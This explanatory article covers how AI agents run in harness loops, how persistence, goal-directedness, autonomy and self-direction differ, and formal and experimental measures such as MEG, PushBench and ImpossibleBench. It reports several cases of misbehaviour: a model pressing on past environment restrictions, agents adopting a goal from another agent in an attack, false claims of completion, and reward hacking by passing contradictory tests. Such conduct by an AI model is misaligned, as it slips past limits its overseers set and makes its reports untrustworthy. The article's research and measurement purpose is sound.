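# Persistent, goal-directed behaviour in AI agents: how it is measured and whether it amounts to autonomy

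## What it means for an AI system to be agentic, persistent and self-directed

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web, editing a file or running a command on a computer, then receives the result and chooses again, until it completes the task or something ends the run. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answered one message at a time in their first years of public use. Agents can work for hours on a single instruction, and Ethan Mollick observes in his newsletter One Useful Thing that a person no longer always has to decide what work to give them.

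Recent AI agents also keep going where earlier ones stopped. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their computing environment, while a new model designed for very long runs often kept trying. In July 2026, the month of that publication, several hundred agents in an OpenAI test began working together without any instruction to do so. Something has clearly changed, but the cause is harder to identify. It could be greater ability, training that discourages giving up, software that restarts a model whenever it halts, or less human supervision. Whether long-running agents count as autonomous depends a good deal on the cause and on what "autonomous" means.

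The term "agent" is used too variously to be much help. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces disparate uses of it back to the 1970s and finds that the leading companies still emphasise different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasises the absence of supervision. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, instead emphasises that the model directs its own processes and use of tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. The engineering sense, a language model in a loop with tools, describes a definite kind of system but doesn't specify how persistent or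 autonomous it is.

### How an agent runs

Programming accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public API, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026). Suppose a user tells an agent to fix a program that rejects valid passwords. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handles such a request. The *harness*, which is the software around the model, sends the model a prompt containing the user's instruction, some standing rules and descriptions of the available tools. The model may reply by requesting an action, such as opening the file that checks passwords. The harness then carries out the action, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back for another reply. The loop ends when the model instead writes a message to the user, whether to report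 a working repair or to ask a question.

A model stops, then, by writing one kind of text instead of another. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes a similar run, in which the model reads two files, writes a patch on the sixth turn, runs the tests on the seventh, switches to a different patch on the eighth and tests again on the ninth. It could have finished after the seventh turn by writing to the user, since nothing in the bare loop made it continue. The loop also had no rule to stop the model however many patches it wrote, require it to work out why the first one failed, or specify when to ask a person for help.

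Developers therefore impose limits from outside the agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists turn limits, timeouts, retry limits and budgets, and warns that a loop without an effective limit can keep calling the model and its tools indefinitely. A *budget* is the amount of text, time or money an agent may use before its run ends. Text is measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

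A budget covers the whole run, whereas the *context window*, the most text a model can take in and produce at once, limits each call. Because the prompt grows with every action, hundreds of actions can fill the window. Codex deals with this by replacing the history with a shorter version and continuing. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, an overview of agents in early 2026, notes that such compression can lose information and that each new session starts with no memory. Without countermeasures, later sessions leave work half finished or declare it complete too soon. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, addresses this with a progress file that one session writes and the next one reads. An agent's *memory* thus consists largely of files. A note recording that the first patch failed, and why, keeps a later session from writing the same patch again, so some of what looks like persistence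 over several days is really the harness's record-keeping.

The harness also determines which folders the agent may change, whether it can reach the internet and which actions need a person's approval. It may let the agent hand parts of a job to *sub-agents*, which are other agents with their own instructions. For example, one sub-agent might search the code while another writes tests.

Two techniques have done much to make models capable of long runs. A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. After a failed patch, for example, it might work through what the error message implies. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes how each technique helps the other. Reinforcement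 learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. Longer reasoning lets the model solve harder problems, which can then be used for training. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way on mathematics and programming, the model's answers grew steadily longer during training.

Developers were running models in this loop before the models could use it well. In April 2023 two software projects, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, attracted a lot of attention by repeatedly prompting GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The first prompt set a goal and asked for a to-do list, and later prompts took the items one at a time. According to Fast Company Middle East, some people called such programs "recursive" because each question to the model built on the last result. The programs often stalled. An early reviewer quoted by Understanding AI complained that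 BabyAGI kept changing its first task instead of moving on to the second. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) observed that Auto-GPT could get stuck in a loop and fail to notice, and *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) reports ending a run whenever an agent kept repeating near-identical commands. Understanding AI attributes the problem to compounding errors. A model that has learned mainly by imitating human text has seen few examples of recovery from its own mistakes, so one small mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes another. Most people had abandoned both projects by the end of 2023. During 2024 AI companies spent a growing share of their training budgets on later stages of training, many of which use reinforcement learning, and agents that could consistently finish jobs of many steps appeared in the second half of that year. The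 programmer Simon Willison (2026) judged that programming agents had become really good by December 2025, because new models could break a complex task into a long chain of actions and carry it out reliably. Willison also reported that by August 2026 Meta was training a model, Muse Spark 1.2, jointly with its own programming agent.

How long an agent runs is weak evidence on its own. AutoGPT could keep running by repeating itself until someone or something cut it off. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own figures on how long Claude Code works before stopping, because a more capable model may finish the same work sooner, which makes its run look less autonomous.

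### Five properties and one failed repair

When the first patch to the password program fails its tests, the agent's next step depends on five properties that people tend to confuse in ordinary talk about agents.

*Capability* is what a system can do when it performs well. An agent with only capability would produce a correct second patch if the user typed "try again", but without that prompt it reports the failure and stops.

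*Persistence* is continuing to work toward a goal after failures or obstacles, when stopping is possible. If a harness restarts a model regardless of what it writes, the model cannot stop, so the length of the run is weak evidence of its persistence. An agent with persistence alone keeps writing patches that have no chance of working, many of them nearly identical, until its budget runs out.

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system uses the abilities it has toward a given goal, and researchers have developed formal measures of it. A weak agent can still be goal-directed. If it reads the error message, runs the one diagnostic it can handle, writes the best patch it can and hands the problem back only when it has nothing left to try, it is more goal-directed than a far stronger agent that could interpret the error log but ignores it. Goal-directedness overlaps with persistence,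 because an agent that quits with a promising repair untried falls short on both. But an agent can also persist without serving its goal, for example by submitting the same failed patch forty times, and it can stop work on an impossible repair without being any less goal-directed.

*Autonomy* is the degree to which a system acts without human decisions along the way. An agent with this property alone, and permission to publish its changes, may install the failed patch and close the job without needing anyone's approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from decisions about capability, though they grant that capability may influence it. For example, a program that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background has more autonomy than a capable agent that must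 consult its user before each action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same idea to organisations. Its five-level scale of "allowed autonomy" records what a system is authorised to do, regardless of what it could technically do, and the paper expects most real applications to stay on the lowest three levels.

Usage data fit this view fairly well. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time, and that this share rose above 40% by 750 sessions. Part of the rise may come from users changing a default setting to suit their preferences. Even so, an agent's autonomy can evidently grow because its user has changed, while the model stays the same.

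Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers *design* an agent to operate without its user, but this leaves out autonomy that an agent gains in practice. The OpenAI model often kept trying when it met a restriction that would have sent an earlier model back to the user. In those cases, it acted with less human involvement than the restriction implied. Its persistence gave it more autonomy in practice than anyone had decided to grant. It seems better to distinguish the autonomy that people allow from the autonomy that an agent exercises, and to expect the two to differ most in persistent agents.

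*Self-direction* is choosing or changing one's own goals, rather than choosing the means to a goal set by someone else. An agent with self-direction alone might drop the password problem after the failed patch and propose redesigning the login page, which nobody had mentioned. The goal would be its own even if the agent did the work badly, asked permission at every step and gave up within minutes. Opening a log file or writing a new test does not count as self-direction, since both serve the repair. *Goal drift*, a gradual departure from the original goal during a run, is not enough either, because an agent can end up on a different task without having chosen it.

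Definitions of agents have long differed on whether to require this last property. Of the accounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare, Franklin and Graesser's (1997) describes an autonomous agent as acting "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge's (1999) describes agents as acting to meet their "design objectives". Newer schemes can hide this difference. Lassiter and Bent use a framework in which goal-directed behaviour covers both forming objectives and achieving them, so an agent that invents a project and one that carries out an assigned project would both score on the same dimension, though they are very different systems. If the password agent works unattended through the night, learns from each failed patch and has the program accepting passwords by morning, it is capable, persistent, goal-directed and, for those hours, highly autonomous, but its goal is still the one the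 user typed.

### A five-level scale of autonomy

The best-known attempts to grade agents sort them into levels, like the scales for self-driving cars. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls.

| Level | Name | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow; the program merely uses its output | The whole flow |
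| 2 | Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | How each function works |
| 3 | Tool call | How functions run, through its choice of tool and inputs | What functions the program performs |
| 4 | Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and which functions to run, when and how | What functions exist |
| 5 | Fully autonomous agent | The creation and running of new code | Nothing |

Of the five properties, this scale tracks autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues describe a higher level as one where people have ceded more control, and they oppose building the highest because, in their analysis, the risks to people grow with each concession. The password agent reaches level 4 as soon as the model determines whether there will be another attempt, so an agent that quits after one patch has the same rank as one that writes forty. The levels don't measure skill, and a clumsy agent can rank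 above a skilled one. They don't measure self-direction either. The paper's closest concept is "proactivity", the amount of goal-directed behaviour a system can take without direct specification from a user, which appears in a separate list of functions.

The top level is less clear than the others. The paper's table puts models that create and execute new code there, which would include the password agent, since it writes patches and runs them. Elsewhere the paper reserves full autonomy for systems that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". The stricter reading is more sensible, because people keep considerable control over an agent when its harness confines it to one folder and lets the user interrupt it.

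Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by what is left for the user to do. At their five levels, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, a consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and carries out the work, and an observer has the least to do. This scale separates agents that would both be at level 4 on the other scale, such as a password agent that submits each patch for approval and one that runs all night alone. A developer could build either with the same model and tools. The scale of user roles is therefore more informative about how much supervision an agent gets in use. Neither scale measures how fully an agent applies its abilities to the repair, because that requires comparing what the agent did with what it could have done.

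## Definitions of goal-directedness that can be calculated

An observer needs a way to tell that an agent has a goal before comparing what it did for that goal with what it could have done. Most definitions precise enough to calculate start from the *intentional stance*, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett presents in *True Believers* (1981) as a strategy for prediction. The observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can expect it to leave a knight alone if taking the knight would lose it a rook. Predicting the same move from the physics of the circuits, which Dennett calls the *physical stance*, would be far too slow. An observer can also take the *design stance* and predict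 that a thing will do what its makers built it to do. People do this when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. He excludes a lectern, even though it could be described as a rational agent that wants to stay where it is, because the supposed desire adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose the desire to match. Attributing a goal therefore has to improve predictions of behaviour compared with some description without the goal, and formal definitions differ mainly in which description they use for the comparison.

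### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two hypotheses about a system. One is that it is a *device*, which follows a rule from what it senses to what it does. The other is that it is an *agent*, which picks the actions that best serve some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Each hypothesis is a weighted mixture, of many possible rules in the first case and of many possible goals and error rates in the second. Each mixture gives a probability to the actions that the observer saw. If the observer begins by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

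$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of those actions under the agent mixture and $M_d$ is their probability under the device mixture.

A falling stone counts as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it falls along a parabola and a wish to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below the set temperature" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". Orseau and colleagues also consider the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network only reacts to the position on the board, but describing it as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A system can therefore qualify as an agent without planning.

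The experiments used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured the agent hypothesis by more than 900 to one. They also favoured the agent hypothesis when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach just by reacting to walls. The method has no third category, so it rated a randomly moving triangle as 92% likely to be a device, although neither hypothesis predicted the movement well.

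In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. If the observer's model allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent hypothesis predicted its path much better than the device hypothesis. If the model held each agent to a single goal, the device hypothesis predicted the path better. An observer who assumes that a long-running agent has one fixed goal could likewise mistake goal drift for the absence of any goal.

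Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes a different formal approach, checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent instead of comparing competing predictions. This check requires the system to act optimally given its beliefs and goal, a standard that is hard to meet for an agent that makes mistakes.

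### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The probability that something is an agent is not a measure of how strongly it pursues a goal. After enough steps, an observer can be nearly certain that a clumsy agent is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a graded score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It compares the hypothesis that a system pursues a particular goal with random guessing, and counts how much better the hypothesis predicts the system's choices:

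$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{q \in Q_U} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D} \Big(\ln q(D \mid s_D) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $U$ | The utility function, which gives each outcome a number and so states the candidate goal |
| $\pi$ | The system's policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each action in each situation |
| $D$ | One of the system's decisions; the sum runs over all of them |
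| $s_D$ | The situation on which a decision depends, such as the text of an error message |
| $n_D$ | The number of options at a decision; one divided by it is the probability that a random guess gives each option |
| $Q_U$ | A set of model agents that pursue $U$ with every attainable degree of success |
| $q$ | One of those model agents, used as a predictor |
| $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ | The average over the situations and choices that the real system produces |

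The set contains bad model agents as well as good ones because a system can pursue a goal incompetently. For each attainable average utility, the set includes the most random policy that attains it. Using the most random policy, the "maximum entropy" of the name, avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, a model agent chooses option $d$ in situation $s$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s])$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favours better options. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large, it almost always takes the best option. The "max" in the formula selects the model agent that best predicts the real system.

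Suppose that the password agent from the previous section has to choose between two repairs after a failed test. The better one is worth +1 and the other −1, and the agent picks the better one 90% of the time. The best predictor is a model agent that also picks it 90% of the time, which requires a $\beta$ of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Its average log-probability is

$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx -0.325$$

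A coin toss would give $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.693$. The difference is about 0.37 *nats*, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. An agent that always picks the better repair is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. An agent that picks at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use the same method in their worked example, where a mouse that moves toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

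A score of zero means that the candidate goal predicts the system's choices no better than chance, not that the choices are random. If the cheese is equally often on the left and on the right, a mouse that always turns left scores zero for cheese even though its moves are entirely predictable. The score is also zero whenever the system cannot affect the outcome. In either case the system may be pursuing another goal that nobody has tested.

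Because the score cannot fall below zero, an agent that always picks the *worse* repair also gets 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they also offer a signed version, which is negative when a system does worse than chance. The signed version seems much better suited to persistent agents. Suppose the repair is impossible and every attempt costs money, so stopping is better. An agent that never stops would get the maximum score under the original definition and −0.69 under the signed one.

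Longer runs also raise the total, because the formula adds up evidence over all decisions. An agent that gets 80% of 200 choices like the one above right would score about 38.5, while an agent that gets 90% of 100 choices right would score 36.8. Raw totals are therefore a poor way to rank agents on tasks of different lengths.

### What the score depends on

The score can only be calculated for a proposed goal, so MacDermott and colleagues also define a version for unknown goals, which is the highest score found across a class of utility functions. They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares in which an agent walks toward a goal while wind sometimes pushes it toward a cliff. When they made the agent take more random moves, both scores fell toward zero. They then gave optimal agents goal areas of different sizes. The score for the actual goal was 37.8 with one goal square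 and 16.8 with three, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

The search for unknown goals, by contrast, gave scores between 32 and 36 regardless of the size of the goal area. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so the goal of reaching those squares predicted its path better than the wider goal for which it was in fact optimal. The researchers knew the real goal because they had set it. If they had not known it, the same search would have led them to a goal that was too narrow.

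Results also depend on how the observer describes the situation. If the description leaves out the variable that a system's goal concerns, the score can be misleadingly low. If it includes the system's own actions, the score can be meaninglessly high, because a broad enough class of goals always includes doing exactly what the system did. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore reveal little. This is the lectern problem again, and the remedy is to define goals over outcomes, such as whether the password program works.

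Measuring goal-directedness also requires choosing where the system ends and its environment begins. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something is an agent always depends on prior choices like this one. The choice matters in practice for language-model agents. If a harness restarts a model each time it gives up on a repair, the model and harness together may look strongly directed toward the repair, while the model alone looks indifferent to it.

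Even a perfect description of a goal would not show where it came from. The password agent scores 0.37 whether a user typed the goal, another program passed it on or the agent came up with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, hundreds of agents adopted a goal from another AI agent. Testers can learn a little about the source by varying the instructions. If the outcome an agent favours changes with them, the agent is following instructions. If the outcome stays the same, the goal has some other source, which could be training or the agent's own choice. The score does not distinguish between these, so a high score is not evidence of self-direction.

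Calculating MEG requires running many policies in the agent's environment, which is easy in a grid world but rarely possible in a company's live computer systems. The score also applies only to the situations the agent encounters, so two almost identical agents can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different places.

### Rival goals that fit the same behaviour

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, in large part because behaviour *underdetermines* goals. Several goals fit any given behaviour equally well, as the mistaken goal in CliffWorld illustrates. A mouse that walks to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food, or it may want to keep the cheese from another mouse. Adding a condition to any of these goals, such as eating the cheese today,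 gives another goal that fits the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a system fits the observer's chosen framework, not a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples against MEG don't work. MEG gives every mouse a score of zero in a grid with no cheese, but they argue that any mouse there would count as directed toward cheese, since wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. They acknowledge the zero score in a footnote and reply that all behaviour is then *equally* goal-directed, which is true only in the sense that none of it is goal-directed. In another example, a mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it moves. They suspect that the score depends on how one models the case, but if every option leads to the same utility, the only model agent is the random one and the score is again zero.

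The central argument, that MEG cannot distinguish goals that lead to the same actions, is harder to answer. "Make the tests pass" and "make the program accept valid passwords" lead to the same patches as long as the tests are sound, so an agent that works well for hours may score highly on both. One reply is that MEG was never presented as a way to choose between them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says that a score relative to a stated goal makes the observer's interpretation explicit, and accepts that a good fit does not show the goal to be the agent's own. Two observers who agree on the goal, the variables and the environment will calculate the same number. Dennett made a similar argument in 1981, when he rejected the suggestion that having beliefs was merely "in the eye of the beholder". He argued that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it then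 predicts is "perfectly objective". The score can likewise be objective even if the choice of goal is not. This is a sound defence of the measurement, but it leaves open which goal the agent has.

A more ambitious reply is to collect better evidence. Goals that lead to the same action in one situation often lead to different actions in another. A tester could give the password agent a faulty test that passes a broken program, then see whether the agent keeps working. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such deliberate changes might separate real goals from ones that merely happen to fit, but leave this to future work. The approach would still have limits. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in new settings from its past behaviour alone, even assuming that an internal model of the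 world guides its actions.

An agent's beliefs complicate the test further. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that people can infer what a dog believes about unattended food because they can assume it wants the food. With AI systems, people are often unsure of both the goal and the beliefs. If the password agent stops once its program passes the faulty test, it may want only to pass, or it may want a working program and believe the test is reliable. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to reduce this uncertainty by combining evidence from behaviour with probes of the model's internal states.

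Dennett eventually conceded much of the objection. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman's beliefs and desires differently. Both predict her behaviour well over the years, but they disagree in some crucial cases, and each treats the failed predictions as noise. Dennett held that there might be no deeper fact to show which of them was right. Donald Davidson had compared such differences in interpretation to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Dennett thought the comparison was flawed because the two scales never yield conflicting predictions, while Brown and Jones sometimes make them.

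How much this matters in practice depends on which goals are being compared. In 1981 Dennett thought that radically different but equally good interpretations were a negligible problem for people, because their behaviour is so varied that few interpretations fit all of it. An agent that has worked for days across many tools also leaves far more evidence than a mouse that has turned left once, so that evidence should rule out most fanciful goals. But the alternatives that matter most are likely to be the hardest to rule out. Doing a job and merely appearing to have done it require nearly the same actions until the agent meets a case where it can appear to have done the job without doing it.

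Rajcic and Søgaard raise another objection, which more evidence about a single agent doesn't answer. They imagine two mice that both smell the cheese and watch each other move. If the mice are competing, one may walk away from the cheese as a bluff, and the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's reasoning, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may be intractable in large environments even with only one agent. Nobody has a workable version for hundreds of agents that exchange messages.

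Rajcic and Søgaard still accept these measures as practical tools for suitable settings, provided that users state their assumptions. The easiest way to meet that condition is to give an agent a task and treat the task as its candidate goal. Everitt and colleagues do this with a measure that compares an agent's results with what its abilities should allow. The tester then doesn't have to discover the agent's goal, only how fully the agent uses its abilities for the assigned task.

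## Experiments on whether agents try hard, finish, and know when to stop

A model can do poorly on a task because it lacks the ability or because it has the ability and doesn't use it, and an ordinary test score doesn't show which. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by testing a model on each part of a task alone, then calculating how well it should do on the whole task if it works as carefully as it did on the parts. A model that does worse than this has left some of its ability unused.

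### How much of its ability a model uses

The tests take place in a simulated world of building blocks, which the model handles by typing commands. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Averaging several readings reduces the error. For an 8 cm block, one reading is typically off by 0.8 cm, and the average of four readings by 0.4 cm.

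To learn how well a model can measure, the researchers gave it the separate job of estimating the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task. The simulation adds errors drawn from that record to the blocks' true heights, picks the two blocks that seem tallest and notes how tall the resulting tower really is. The average over 10,000 rounds is the height that the model should reach if it estimates heights as well as it did when that was its only job. The goal-directedness score compares this figure with the towers that the model actually built:

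$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{model}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{full}} - \bar{R}_{\text{random}}}$$

In the tower task, $\bar{R}_{\text{model}}$ is the average height of the towers the model actually builds, and $\bar{R}_{\text{random}}$ is the average height for two blocks picked at random. $\bar{R}_{\text{full}}$ is the simulation's estimate of the best average height the model could reach given its measured ability. The score is the fraction of the gap between $\bar{R}_{\text{random}}$ and $\bar{R}_{\text{full}}$ that the model closes.

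Suppose there are four blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and a builder who knew every height would average 17 cm. Say that a model's errors in the measuring job predict towers of 16.8 cm, but its real towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is

$$\frac{16.2 - 15}{16.8 - 15} = \frac{1.2}{1.8} \approx 0.67$$

A weaker model would score 1, despite building lower towers, if its errors predicted an average height of 16.0 cm and its towers averaged exactly that. A negative score means the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its ability.

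In one of the other tasks, the model is given the block heights at the start and has to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible, which requires considering many arrangements. Another also has the model build the towers, while the simulation replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupts it with a passage from Wikipedia. The last task withholds the heights again, so the model has to measure the blocks, plan the towers and build them.

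In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that are now several generations old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability, followed closely by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even the first two seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that required measuring, though the margin of error included a full score. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but they did no better than the other models when building was the last step of a larger task, which gave them lower scores.

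Much of the shortfall came from taking too few measurements. Every model took significantly fewer readings when measuring a block's height was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. Long prompts can also make models less accurate. To test whether this explained the shortfall, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves, so length was not the main cause, except perhaps for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

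Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when instructed to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. The difference was clearest with five blocks. But even when encouraged, the model built towers far shorter than its measuring ability predicted.

Another test measures persistence almost directly. The model has to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapses once it reaches a certain height, and can then rebuild or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that rebuilt more readily also had higher goal-directedness scores. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness may be a fairly stable property of a model. The evidence for this is limited to eight models and one world of blocks, and they say that establishing it would take hundreds of tasks in many domains.

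The researchers also left out runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, so runs that never stop don't lower a model's score. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, but developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. If so, a model that takes a single reading could be trading the goal in the prompt against those other goals.

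### Whether agents finish a long count

The block-stacking tasks in the main experiment have at most five blocks. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on jobs that require a great many fairly easy steps. In its benchmark, PushBench, an agent has to deliver a stated number of items, and an automatic checker counts the distinct valid ones. The run succeeds only if this count reaches the target, whatever the agent claims.

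In the first set of 36 tasks, the agent searches three open-source software projects for 10, 25, 50 or 100 items that match a description, such as test files or pieces of documentation. The step budget rises from 30 for 10 items to 180 for 100. Cai and colleagues ran three OpenAI models in two simple agent programs, one of their own and one made with LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. They also varied the *controller*, the part of the harness that carries out the model's actions. The standard controller does whatever the model requests. A gated controller prevents the run from ending before the checker's count reaches the target. A state-tracking controller does the same and also records the items already submitted and the search pages already seen.

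| Model | Agent program | Success, standard | Success, gated | Success, state-tracking | Duplicate submissions, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Own | 3% | 8% | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | LangGraph | 8% | 3% | 72% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | Own | 31% | 33% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | LangGraph | 31% | 39% | 72% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | Own | 31% | 47% | 69% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | LangGraph | 17% | 22% | 78% | 66% |

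Under the standard controller, many of the agents that could find 10 items had a success rate of zero when the target was 50 or 100. In LangGraph, GPT-4.1 mini never quit early, but it ran out of budget in 92% of its runs because it kept submitting items that the checker had already accepted. GPT-5.4, a better model, ran out of budget in only 25% of its runs but quit before reaching the target in 58%. It also finished fewer tasks in LangGraph than GPT-4.1.

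False claims of completion were less common than duplicates or early exits. In the second set of tasks, agents worked through lists of small jobs, such as checking a data file. False claims occurred there in only one configuration, which had added memory, in 4 of 24 runs for each of two models.

The gated controller, which stopped agents from quitting, helped little. For GPT-4.1 in LangGraph, it raised success by 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 22, because the agent spent the rest of its budget on repeats. The state-tracking controller raised success by 42 points because it removed duplicates before submission and moved the agent on to search pages it hadn't seen. Across all models and both programs, it reached 69% to 78% success with no duplicates. When Cai and colleagues tested its components separately, filtering out duplicates did no better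 than the gated controller, while remembering search pages brought success to 44%, compared with 72% for the full controller.

With the state-tracking controller, GPT-4.1 mini did about as well as GPT-5.4, so most of what the small model lacked on these tasks was bookkeeping, which software can supply. But this controller doesn't let the model stop early, so the 69–78% reflects the model and harness together. The result also depends on a checker that can judge each item during the run.

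The results on the lists of small jobs were starker but harder to interpret. No agent finished a list under the standard or gated controller. With a state-tracking controller adapted to these jobs, GPT-4.1 mini finished 50% of the lists, GPT-4.1 29% and GPT-5.4 25%. Without such a controller, GPT-5.4 got no jobs accepted, yet it finished 46% of the lists when given a general-purpose memory system. This suggests that its failures were probably due to trouble following the procedure. Cai and colleagues did find that agents often inspected the same job repeatedly, or forgot to run the check or submit their work.

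Commercial agents did better than experimental programs, but they also tended to fail at high counts. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each found 50 items in seven of nine tasks, but found 100 in only three of nine. Telling them to keep a checklist of accepted items, rejected items and the number remaining changed neither figure. Nine tasks are too few for a precise rate, and these products have instructions and other features that outsiders can't see.

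### Coding tasks that agents cannot solve honestly

An agent in PushBench should always keep going until it reaches the target, whereas *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) sets tasks where the agent should stop. It takes programming problems with written specifications and automatic tests, and alters the tests to contradict the specifications. In the password example, an altered test might require the program to reject a password that the specification calls valid. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification, so passing the altered tests always means breaking the rules. The pass rate is therefore the rate of *reward hacking*, which is earning the score for a task without doing what the task was meant to require.

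Faulty tests of this kind make passing the tests a different goal from writing a working program. In one version, a single test has the wrong expected answer. In the other, two tests require different answers for the same input, so no ordinary program could pass both. Zhong and colleagues made both versions for 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software projects.

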